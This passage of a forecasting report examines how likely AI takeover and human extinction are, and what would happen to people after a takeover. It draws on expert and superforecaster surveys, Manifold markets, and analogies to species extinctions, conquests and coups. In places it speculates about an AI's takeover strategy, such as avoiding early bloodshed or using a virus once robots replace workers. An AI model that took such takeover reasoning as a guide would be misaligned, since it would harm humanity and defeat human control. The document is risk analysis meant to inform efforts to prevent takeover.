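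The worried group probably disagreed with him about how often people would survive. If the definition covered only a quarter of the AI takeovers they expected, their 20% would imply an 80% chance of a takeover by 2100, which seems too pessimistic even for them. But the 60% check can't settle this, because a takeover that kills nobody wouldn't count under either that check or the original definition.

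The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes permanent dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But it had struggled to specify how such a question would be resolved, and its worried advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. It agreed that the important thing to define in future was AI control of resources and power. It liked Greenblatt's suggestion to ask whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

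This test would let a forecaster separate control from treatment by predicting first whether AIs will have the power to kill everyone, and then whether they will use it. The test alone is too broad, because a perfectly obedient AI in charge of an army might also be able to kill everyone. Greenblatt therefore added a requirement that either nobody intended the AIs to be successors, or those who appointed them would later wish they had chosen better-aligned AIs or kept control themselves. Somebody would have to judge whether they would regret the choice, perhaps under AI rule. Greenblatt himself thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

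### The same people over a thousand years

Participants in the collaboration also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, a smaller gap than the 20 percentage points between them on existential catastrophe by 2100.

Both groups thought that AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains would very probably exist by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

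Much of the dispute seems to be about when AI will be in charge, and perhaps less of it is about how people would then fare. If both groups were certain that AI would displace humans at some point in the thousand years, and that the bad outcomes could come only afterwards, the 40% and 30% would be forecasts of how likely AI in charge is to turn out badly for people, and the groups would nearly agree. Neither assumption is safe. AI under human control could also cause a disaster, and people might hand over power willingly, which wouldn't be a takeover.

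### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that should change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to below 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would raise this chance a lot. The team developed 75 forecasting questions from these interviews.

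Eight superforecasters answered the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and the team used the results to help choose a shortlist of thirteen, two of which came from an existing platform. The superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered three or six each, and no question had more than six expert answers.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much each forecaster expected to learn from the answer. Let U be extinction by 2100 and C the earlier event. If a forecaster's probability for U moves from q to p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, puts the size of the change at

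D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero if the probability doesn't move and grows as it moves further. The value of the question is the average change, weighted by the chance of each answer:

Value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Learning whether U itself will happen has the highest possible value, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Dividing an event's value by this maximum gives a percentage. An alarming event can still score low if the forecaster is nearly sure that it won't happen.

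On this measure, the superforecasters found the interview questions due to resolve by 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular platform questions for the same period. The ranking of individual questions was much less certain, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

### Losing access to money, votes or movement

Among the questions for 2030, both groups scored one that the study called an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" highest. It resolves yes if AI systems do at least one of these things in some country by 2030:

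- for at least a year, keep 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their financial assets, or keep domestic entities from assets worth 0.5% of GDP
- prevent 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for at least three months
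- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

The experts gave this event a 37% chance on average, and thought it would multiply the risk of AI extinction by 1.9. Applied to the whole expert group's average of 17%, this gives about 32% with the event. The chance without it has to bring the total back to 17%:

P(extinction | no event) = (0.17 − 0.37 × 0.32) / 0.63 ≈ 0.08

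The forecasts of about 32% with the event and 8% without it are composites and may not match any one expert's view. Only five experts answered the question, and the one who thought the event would triple the risk gave the event only a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who gave the average answer to every question would get a value of about 10% of the maximum, whereas the five experts' own values averaged 1.26%.

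The superforecasters' averages can't be combined. They gave AI extinction a 0.25% chance and the event a 16% chance, and on average they thought the event would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. Together, these figures would imply a 0.54% chance of both the event and extinction happening, more than double the overall chance of extinction. One superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance, caused most of this inconsistency by estimating that it would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. On average, the other seven did not change their forecasts.

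That person's answers are coherent on their own. The chance that the event happens and extinction follows is 0.05% (0.005 × 0.10), half of the total risk of 0.1%. Finding out whether the event happens would therefore be very informative. The formula gives 25% of the maximum, as McCaslin and colleagues reported. The same person's answers in the earlier quick round gave only 1.8%.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered this event, in which AI locks people out of public life, together with three others. In one of these, a panel of experts concludes that cheap, extinction-level pathogens are feasible. In another, AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the response is weak. In the last, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power. By then two of the seven had raised their estimates, and the group's average for human extinction caused by AI was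 0.94%. If all four events happened, the average would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, so the group would still expect humanity to survive the century.

### How far this is from a takeover

The question on administrative disempowerment could resolve yes without an AI taking power from anyone. Its assets condition covers AI systems that a domestic organisation deploys, so it could be met if a bank's fraud software froze too many accounts. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in a year over possible financial crime. A government that used obedient AI to censor the internet might also count. The expert who proposed the idea had in mind a situation in which people lose control of their own lives, suffer significant harm and get an inadequate response, but the final wording left out the harm and the response.

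The 32% is therefore a forecast of extinction after a warning sign, and many of the futures it covers contain no takeover. It can still give a lower bound. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over, then

P(extinction | event) = P(takeover | event) × P(extinction | takeover and event)

and since the chance of a takeover can't exceed 100%, the last term can't be below 32%. If the event made a takeover 64% likely, for example, it would be 50%. The bound fails if people could use AI to cause extinction without any takeover, say by designing a pathogen, which the study's definition of AI extinction allows.

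### The Manifold version

The study also led to a set of linked markets on Manifold, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human …*. In May 2026, their prices implied a 34% chance that AI will reduce humanity to below 5,000 people if it causes an administrative disempowerment before 2030, and an 8% chance if it doesn't.

These are almost the same as the experts' 32% and 8%, but the agreement is hardly independent support. Apparently only two people had traded, for a total of 230 units of play money, and they may have read the study.

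If the event has a 20% chance, the total probability of such an extinction is

0.20 × 34% + 0.80 × 8% = 13.2%

The Metaculus forecast was a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to below 5,000 people by 2100. Manifold's prices would give 8% even if the event were certain not to happen, so no probability of the event could reconcile the two.

The prices were barely consistent with one another. They implied a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and a 13% chance if they don't, so the overall chance must be at least 13%. They also implied a 13% chance if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so the overall chance can be at most 13%. Both can hold only if traders are certain that no such shutdown will happen and that revenue will keep doubling. More likely, nobody had made the trades needed to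 make the prices consistent.

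## Surveys that merge extinction with loss of control, and researchers who separate them

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe left out most futures in which people lose control but stay alive. Other surveys combine those futures with extinction in a single question, so each respondent gives one probability for both.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety or on reducing other threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

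Two people can give the same answer to this question while holding opposite views of how humans would fare. Here are two invented respondents, who both think that these outcomes could come only from an AI takeover and that any takeover would be permanent:

| | Dora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 24% | 1% |
| Everyone lives comfortably but never regains control | 1% | 24% |
| Answer to the merged question | 25% | 25% |
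| Extinction given a takeover | 96% | 4% |

Dora expects a takeover to kill everyone and Felix expects nearly the reverse, but both would answer the survey with 25%. Dora's answer would stay the same even if an argument converted her to Felix's view, because for both of them the merged answer is the probability of a takeover. That probability is the denominator of the conditional forecast and contains no information about the numerator.

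Real respondents differ in more ways than this, because they don't agree on what disempowerment is. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. If that person gave the median answer of 25%, extinction made up less than 40% of it. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, which excludes a deliberate handover to AI successors that share many human values. A third would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. It is unclear how this person would answer the question, since a future without humans sounds like extinction. One respondent wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

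The question also doesn't mention AI, so even the 25% can't be read as the group's probability of an AI takeover. The respondent who found disempowerment hard to define thought full extinction would be fairly difficult to bring about, and had mostly been thinking of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others may have counted a permanent dictatorship run by people with obedient AI, which would disempower nearly everyone. Attendees were aware of this risk, since 73% wanted more resources to go towards preventing humans from using AI to seize power.

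### Who answered

Some readers of the results objected to who was invited. One complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared a cluster of views, told them to read memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders and key thinkers. This critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another named five schools of thought that a representative meeting would include, among them academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

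The organiser who responded accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people worried about it, and that some attendees had read the memos before taking the survey. But attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and the organiser thought many people had probably completed the survey before reading them.

This reply is fairly convincing about the memos, which were mostly a concern for the survey's questions on how to allocate money and effort. It does little to support the 25% figure, because somebody who thinks the danger is one in a thousand has little reason to spend a weekend at such a meeting. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%. A Harvard audience was even more pessimistic when asked a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event and lists self-selection among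 the likely reasons.

### The same merger in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs a much larger series of surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, rather than people who chose to attend an event. It has usually paid participants, and its invitations describe the topic broadly without mentioning AI risk. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one.

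| What the question asked about | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

The word "similarly" makes these questions narrower than the summit's. Felix, who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule, might consider that outcome permanent but far less severe than extinction, and answer 1%. Or he might think losing the whole future is about as bad as dying out, and answer 25%. So a low answer could come from someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or from someone who thinks it is likely but would be fairly pleasant for the people living through it.

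The question about control comes closest to asking about a takeover. Respondents gave the second outcome in the table a higher probability than the first in both years, which is inconsistent, because any such disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 1,321 people answered the general question in 2023 and 661 answered the one about control. Mentioning a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, the wording moved the median from 5% to 10%, which is a reason not to put much weight on the exact level of any of these answers.

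AI Impacts added the merged questions in 2022 to check how people were interpreting an existing question, not to find out whether people would survive. The existing question asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, and respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the group wanted to know whether people were using "extremely bad" for things much milder than extinction. The medians for the merged questions were again 5% and 10%, so the group guessed that much of the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was for disasters on the scale of extinction.

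That seems a reasonable use of the merged wording, but the averages don't fit it as well. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the merged questions. One possible explanation is that some researchers consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The question format could equally explain the gap, since people who have to spread 100% over several outcomes may give less to each. Every respondent answered both kinds of question, so comparing each person's answers might help decide between these explanations. The comparison still wouldn't show how much of the merged probability was for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

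### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts kept the merged question in its next survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, the median answer to the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

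The median had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. Only about 10% of those invited responded this time, and the surveyors thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

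Portfolio warns readers not to treat the figures as probabilities of extinction, a mistake the wording makes easy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the 2023 edition, criticises the framing of the question more generally. Reporting the answers without the second half of the question exaggerates the risk of death. But the survey may also understate the risk of takeover, because researchers may have given low answers if they did not consider a comfortable loss of control severe enough to count.

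Asking what would cause the disaster doesn't solve the problem either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question to 241 language models and also asked for the most likely cause. The median estimate was 10%, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the cause. That narrows down how the disaster happens, but loss of control could cover both AI exterminating humanity and AI looking after people in perpetuity. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The models' closer agreement isn't much evidence, though. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

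### Paul Christiano's breakdown

Surveys could avoid this problem by asking about each outcome separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging a disaster by whether humans survive biologically, whether civilisation can still function, and whether people retain meaningful agency. An AI takeover by definition ends meaningful human agency, but it doesn't determine whether humans survive or civilisation still functions.

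In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published separate probabilities for a bad future and for everyone dying, partly because people kept confusing the two.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| of which by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| of which by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
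| of which because of a takeover | 11% |
| of which for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He defines powerful AI as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. He defines takeover as AI systems governing the world when people have failed to build ones that share human values or care a lot about helping. This is close to the definition used here, though he doesn't specify that the AIs act against their developers' intentions. He says a takeover need not kill anyone and might not even produce a terrible future, although he expects the future to be pretty bad on average.

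His numbers give the conditional forecast directly:

P(most humans die | takeover) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 50%

Both figures come from one person, so this avoids the problem of dividing one group's median by another. The deaths have to occur within ten years of powerful AI, whereas he originally gave no time limit for takeover. He later clarified that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the same ten years, so the division is roughly valid. But if AIs seized power in the eighth year and most people died in the thirteenth, the takeover would count and the deaths would not. The 50% is therefore probably a little low as an estimate of the chance that most people would eventually die after a takeover.

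"Most" means more than half, so the 50% covers a takeover that killed five billion people as well as one that killed everyone, and is not a probability of extinction. Christiano said the probability he gave to most people dying was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die on average. That would follow if he mainly imagines either a small death toll or a very large one.

A merged question would also have concealed his estimate of how often most people die after a takeover. His 46% combines 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or humanity driving itself crazy. If the 9% counts as extinction, as he roughly treated it, his answer to the summit's question would have been at least 31%, and up to 46% if all the other failures counted as disempowerment. Outcomes in which most people die make up 20 of those 31 percentage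 points, or 65%, and 43% of the larger total, compared with 50% for takeovers alone.

### How much the 50% can bear

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Taken literally, this could mean rounding each figure to the nearest of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. His 22% would then become 30%, his 11% would become 10%, and the conditional probability would fall from a half to a third. He also said that only the 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and still less to the others.

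When a reader remarked that his numbers implied a good chance of people surviving a takeover, Christiano answered that survival depends mainly on AI systems caring a small amount about humans. They might do so because of ordinary morality, because training gave them messy and complicated values, or because of acausal trade. Whether that would be enough is a separate argument. Christiano admitted that he hadn't thought deeply about the chance of survival, since a world run by AIs that care little about people looked bad to him either way. He thought it mattered whether the probability that everyone dies was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he should work on.

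Careful forecasts of what would happen after an AI takeover are scarce, partly because better estimates rarely change the plans of people trying to prevent a takeover.

In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although the quoted words are about control. If Christiano's 2023 figures apply here, most people would survive in about half of such cases.

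### A reply that also arrives at a half

One of the people who replied to Christiano in 2023 worked out a similar estimate from different starting points. This person set aside 33% for the possibility that events would fit none of the available categories. Of the remaining 67%, a tenth went to existential catastrophes from misuse of AI. In the rest, the commenter gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, and a 40% chance that the takeover would come first:

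P(takeover) = 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%

The commenter thought many humans would go on to live pretty reasonable lives in about half of AI takeovers. The remaining takeovers have a probability of 12%, and adding nearly 7% for misuse gives about 19%, which is within the commenter's own estimate of 15% to 20% for everyone dying.

Christiano's bad half and the commenter's cover different outcomes. Christiano's includes takeovers that kill more than half of humanity, perhaps leaving billions of survivors. The commenter's seems to consist mostly of takeovers that kill everyone, because otherwise the total would fall below 15%. In the other half, the commenter expects many people to live reasonably well. Christiano's other half requires only that most people don't die within the time limit, so they could be living in comfort, in confinement, or in conditions worse than death.

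The similar numbers should not be read as two measurements of the same thing. The commenter noticed that many of them were close to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this area. People also tend to answer one half when they have no idea.

### Buck Shlegeris's estimate for the next ten years

In a discussion of the summit survey in 2026, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction within ten years. He instead gave a probability of about 35% for an AI takeover in that time, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about 50% of currently living people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

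If Shlegeris accepts these figures exactly, then

expected fatalities = 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5%

P(extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

With about eight billion people alive, the first result is an average of 1.4 billion deaths.

The 9% doesn't answer the reader's question, because Shlegeris's ten-year limit applies to when the takeover happens, while Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within the following 300 years. An extinction in the 2300s could therefore count toward the 9%. Greenblatt gave no formal limit for the other deaths, though he said in the same discussion that he imagined most of them coming within a few years of the takeover. If takeovers were equally likely at any point in the decade and all the deaths came exactly three years later, takeovers in the last three years would kill people only after the decade had ended. Expected fatalities within the decade would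 then be 70% of 17.5%, or about 12%.

Shlegeris also expects far more deaths from takeover than Christiano did in 2023, but only because he thinks a takeover is more likely, at 35% compared with Christiano's 22%. Both expect a takeover to kill roughly half of humanity on average. A merged question would have made them look further apart than Dora and Felix, who both answer 25% but disagree about almost everything else.

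## Historical comparisons: species, conquests and coups

Christiano and Greenblatt expect a takeover to kill roughly half of humanity on average, and they rely mainly on judgements about what AIs would want and do. Another approach is to look at what happened when one group gained power over another. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. They use the frequency of an outcome within it as a starting probability, which they then adjust. No AI has taken over the world, so forecasters have to decide which past events are similar enough to count, and their choice largely determines the estimate.

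### Starting from a thin record

The choice of method matters a lot even for events that have happened before. In 2024 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, looked at the chance of a solar storm as strong as the great one of 1859. Fitting a curve to recent storms and extending it to extreme ones gives 0.7% per decade. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for sparse data, gives 11.3%, sixteen times as much. The rule estimates the chance of an event as

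(number of times it happened + 1) / (number of opportunities + 2)

With one such storm in 165 years, the formula gives 2/167, or about 1.2% a year. For something that has never happened, it gives 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of opportunities, so the estimate depends on what counts as an opportunity.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applies a similar formula, 0.5/(n + 1), to inventions that people could reasonably have feared would wipe out humanity, none of which did. The formula gives a 5% chance that the next such invention will if he groups them into nine broad categories, and a 0.6% chance if he counts about eighty inventions separately.

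The fact that none of the nine categories killed everyone also rules out little. If each had carried a 40% chance of doing so, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. And people could only compile this list if humanity had survived, however high the risk was.

### Six classes for superhuman AI

The inventions are one of six reference classes in Freitas-Groff's collection. He assumes that superhuman AGI exists and estimates how likely it is to cause human extinction, and how much of the resources otherwise available to humans it would control. These are his weighted averages for a fifty-year period:

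| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources, or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|
| New species much more capable than their neighbours | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | none |
| Governments and companies | none | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% (chance of transforming the world) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% (share of the economy) |
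| Defective products, such as recalled cars and drugs | 2.3% (chance of a serious defect) | none |

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. An ordinary weighted average gives a 3.75% chance of extinction. A geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for pooling estimates, gives 0.03%. The gap is large because tiny numbers have much more influence on a geometric mean. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric method gives about 0.1%.

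He calls the work rough and non-academic, and doesn't want readers to treat the results as definitive. He considers the records of AI incidents and product defects especially uninformative. AI systems had killed too few people for any statistical distribution to fit the data, and it is hard to say which product recalls are comparable to the end of humanity.

He also discusses the complaint that this kind of forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the comparison that suits it. He answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing them all at least shows which ones a person needs to reach a very high or very low number. In his collection, only the comparison with large animals that died out after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above 50%, but that doesn't settle whether it is the right comparison.

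### Most of the classes say little about the aftermath

Dividing his chance of extinction by his figure for AI control does not give P(extinction | takeover), because the control figure is mostly an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover. A 20% share could mean that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy, perhaps while still obeying humans. The division would give 24% with the ordinary averages (3.75/15.7) and 0.1% with the geometric ones (0.03/25.8).

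The figures for governments, companies and automation are about how much power AI might gain, and those for product defects are about how often things go wrong. At most, these help forecast whether a takeover occurs. The extinction figures for asteroids and past inventions mix the chance of a disaster with its severity, and an asteroid impact involves no decision about how to treat survivors. Only the species class includes a victor whose treatment of the losers we can observe.

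Even there, the 6.7% is the wrong number to use after a takeover. About half of the world's species of megafauna, or large animals, went extinct after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff includes this 50%, but also divides it by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, because no primate other than humans seems to have driven anything extinct. This gives 6.25% and 0.11%. Dividing is reasonable for forecasting what happens when a clever new species appears, but a forecast conditional on takeover should leave out the species that never took over.

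### Humans and other species

Without the division, the share of losers that die out depends on which animals a forecaster counts. It is 67% for genera (groups of related species) of megafauna, 50% for species of megafauna, 34% for large and medium-sized mammals, and 16% for all mammals, based on a projection for the next hundred years. Most adult humans are megafauna by the usual cut-off of about 44 kilograms, but there are eight billion people spread over every continent, and few of the lost species were as numerous or widespread.

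All of these percentages come from one takeover, so counting more mammals would not show whether humans were unusually destructive or unusually gentle victors.

The fifty-year limit also complicates the comparison, because the megafauna died out over roughly 36,000 years and an AI might act far faster than Stone Age hunters. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two possibilities. In one, AI changes the world at the speed of a biological species, so almost nothing dies out within fifty years. In the other, the damage depends on how much computation has taken place, and all of it happens within fifty years. Applying these weights to the 50% would give a 25% chance of extinction within fifty years.

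Large animals seem to have fared worse where humans arrived suddenly. Humans wiped out an estimated 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they were newcomers, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the worry about very rapid AI progress. If he is right that suddenness was the cause, people might fare better under AI that became powerful slowly enough for them to adapt.

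Extinction is also a poor measure of how surviving species have fared. Wildlife populations in the main global index have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970, so a species can lose most of its members and still be far from extinct. By analogy, even if human extinction is unlikely, expected fatalities could be very high, or the human population could dwindle because AIs leave it little room.

An animal's usefulness to humans doesn't reliably predict how it fared. Hunters needed mammoths for meat, but nobody owned the herds, so nobody had much reason to spare the last ones. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the mammoths' extinction. Farmers do own their herds, and as a result people and livestock now far outweigh all wild mammals. Chickens are in no danger of extinction, but many live in conditions that a human might well consider worse than death.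 Being useful to the victor can keep the losers alive without making their lives good, though an AI with capable machines may have no use for humans.

Conservation is the more hopeful precedent. Humans don't need gorillas or have much reason to fear them, and gorillas survive partly because some people care enough to set land aside. But few gorillas remain, and they live where humans let them. If an AI treated humans this way, this report would class the outcome as confinement. That outcome depends on the AI caring about humans a little, and how humans treat animals can't show whether it would.

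### Conquered peoples

Conquest is in some ways a closer comparison, because the losers can negotiate, revolt and work. Freitas-Groff considered including vanished indigenous groups, and cites a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear. He left these groups out because much of this loss is absorption into a larger society, and the descendants are still alive. That is a sound reason when estimating extinction, but it excludes useful cases for forecasting how the losers are treated, because people who lost their land, language and self-government were disempowered even if they survived. It is also hard to see what absorption would mean between humans and AIs, since they can't intermarry.

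How conquered people fared seems to have depended heavily on what the conquerors wanted. Spanish colonists in the Andes needed workers for their silver mines and forced villagers to do the work. British settlers in Tasmania wanted land for sheep and had little use for the people living on it, most of whom were dead within a few decades. But disease and overwork also killed enormous numbers of people in Spanish America, so being needed gave at best partial protection.

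*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts mass killings within countries where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is unproductive. Its data on countries and ethnic groups support the importance of resources such as oil and diamonds. Human labour would probably be worth very little to an advanced AI, while land, energy and minerals would still be valuable, so the model suggests a greater risk to humans. But part of the motive in the model is that rival groups must share the income, and killing people reduces the number of claimants. An AI with effectively all power wouldn't have this motive because it wouldn't have to share anything, though it might still want the land.

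A victor may also kill the losers because it fears them. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weak and strong armies can both endanger civilians. Soldiers in weak armies become desperate and are less able to choose their targets, while strong armies are better at killing civilians if the government sees some purpose in it. An AI that was barely winning might therefore kill people out of desperation. Once it had overwhelming power, it would no longer have that reason, and people's survival would depend on whether killing them served any of its goals.

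### Are coups a guide?

Greenblatt thinks human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for the person seizing power. He expects the same to hold for AIs, which is one reason he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of humanity rather than nearly everyone. Killing many people early would make events less predictable and could provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI could keep accumulating power instead. He also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%.

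Commenters on his post objected that coup leaders want a country to rule, which requires people, while an AI wouldn't need subjects. One added that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to replace human workers, a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

Greenblatt answered that rulers need very few citizens where most wealth comes from minerals, yet coups there don't become massacres. Another critic thought this was because such regimes still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder could bring sanctions. An AI with its own industry would not need to sell to anyone. The findings of Esteban and colleagues also make the example less reassuring, since they expect mass killings to be most likely in resource-rich countries with unproductive labour, even if the killing doesn't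 happen on the day of the coup.

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved deaths. But the typical death toll is a tiny share of the country's population, which is the comparison Greenblatt has in mind.

The death rate among a coup's losers may be a better guide to an AI takeover than the death rate across the whole population. The losers of a coup are the ousted rulers and their allies, while most of the population are bystanders. Suppose a coup in a country of ten million people topples a government of 200, and 40 of them die. The coup has killed 0.0004% of the country but 20% of the losers. In an AI takeover, all of humanity loses power, so it is not obvious that ordinary people would fare as well as bystanders do in a coup.

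De Bruin also found that coups against military regimes are less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and they tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to the end. If this carries over to AI, a takeover would be more violent when people couldn't tell how strong the AI was, or expected it to kill them even if they surrendered. An AI that could credibly promise to treat people well might meet much less resistance.

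The violence can continue after the new rulers take power. According to *Deterring threats and settling scores*, regimes installed by coups repress people pre-emptively, to deter those they have excluded from power and to take revenge. An AI might have no interest in revenge, but it would have a reason to deter people as long as they could threaten it. The analogy with coups therefore gives some reason to expect few deaths during an AI takeover, but much less reason to expect good treatment afterwards.

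### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

Kiel Brennan-Marquez is more optimistic, arguing that relations between unequal powers usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Humans could probably eradicate bees but benefit from their pollination. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimming away is easier than exterminating them. Most plankton live and die without people noticing. More power would make an AI better at destroying humans, but also better at getting what it wants without a fight.

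From these patterns he estimates the chance of catastrophe given a misaligned AI that seeks power. He puts a 5% chance on its goals converging with ours, 25% on direct conflict and 70% on goals that have nothing to do with us. He estimates the chance of catastrophe at zero with convergence, 25% with conflict and 2% to 3% with unrelated goals. Using the higher figure:

(0.05 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.03) ≈ 8%

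His own total is about 9%, but his written sum uses 50% for conflict instead of the 25% in his list. Using 50% would make the total nearly 15%.

A bigger problem is that Brennan-Marquez bases these proportions on how humans relate to other species in general, and a great many of those species live in the deep sea, where they are safe largely because humans don't want to live there. People live on land, near the power stations and mines that an AI might want, and he himself says that conflict usually comes from competition for resources in the same environment. If unrelated goals led to catastrophe 16% of the time, the projected extinction rate for mammals, his total would rise to 17%. With the 50% figure for megafauna, it would be 41%.

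His condition is also much weaker than a takeover, because an AI that seeks power may fail to get it or may settle for a share. Those cases account for many of his peaceful outcomes. He argues that powerful groups often avoid conflict because weak ones can retaliate. After a takeover, people could do little to retaliate, so the AI would have one less reason to attack them but also one less reason to hold back. The bees are protected because humans can't easily replace them, whereas an AI might be able to replace people in everything they do.

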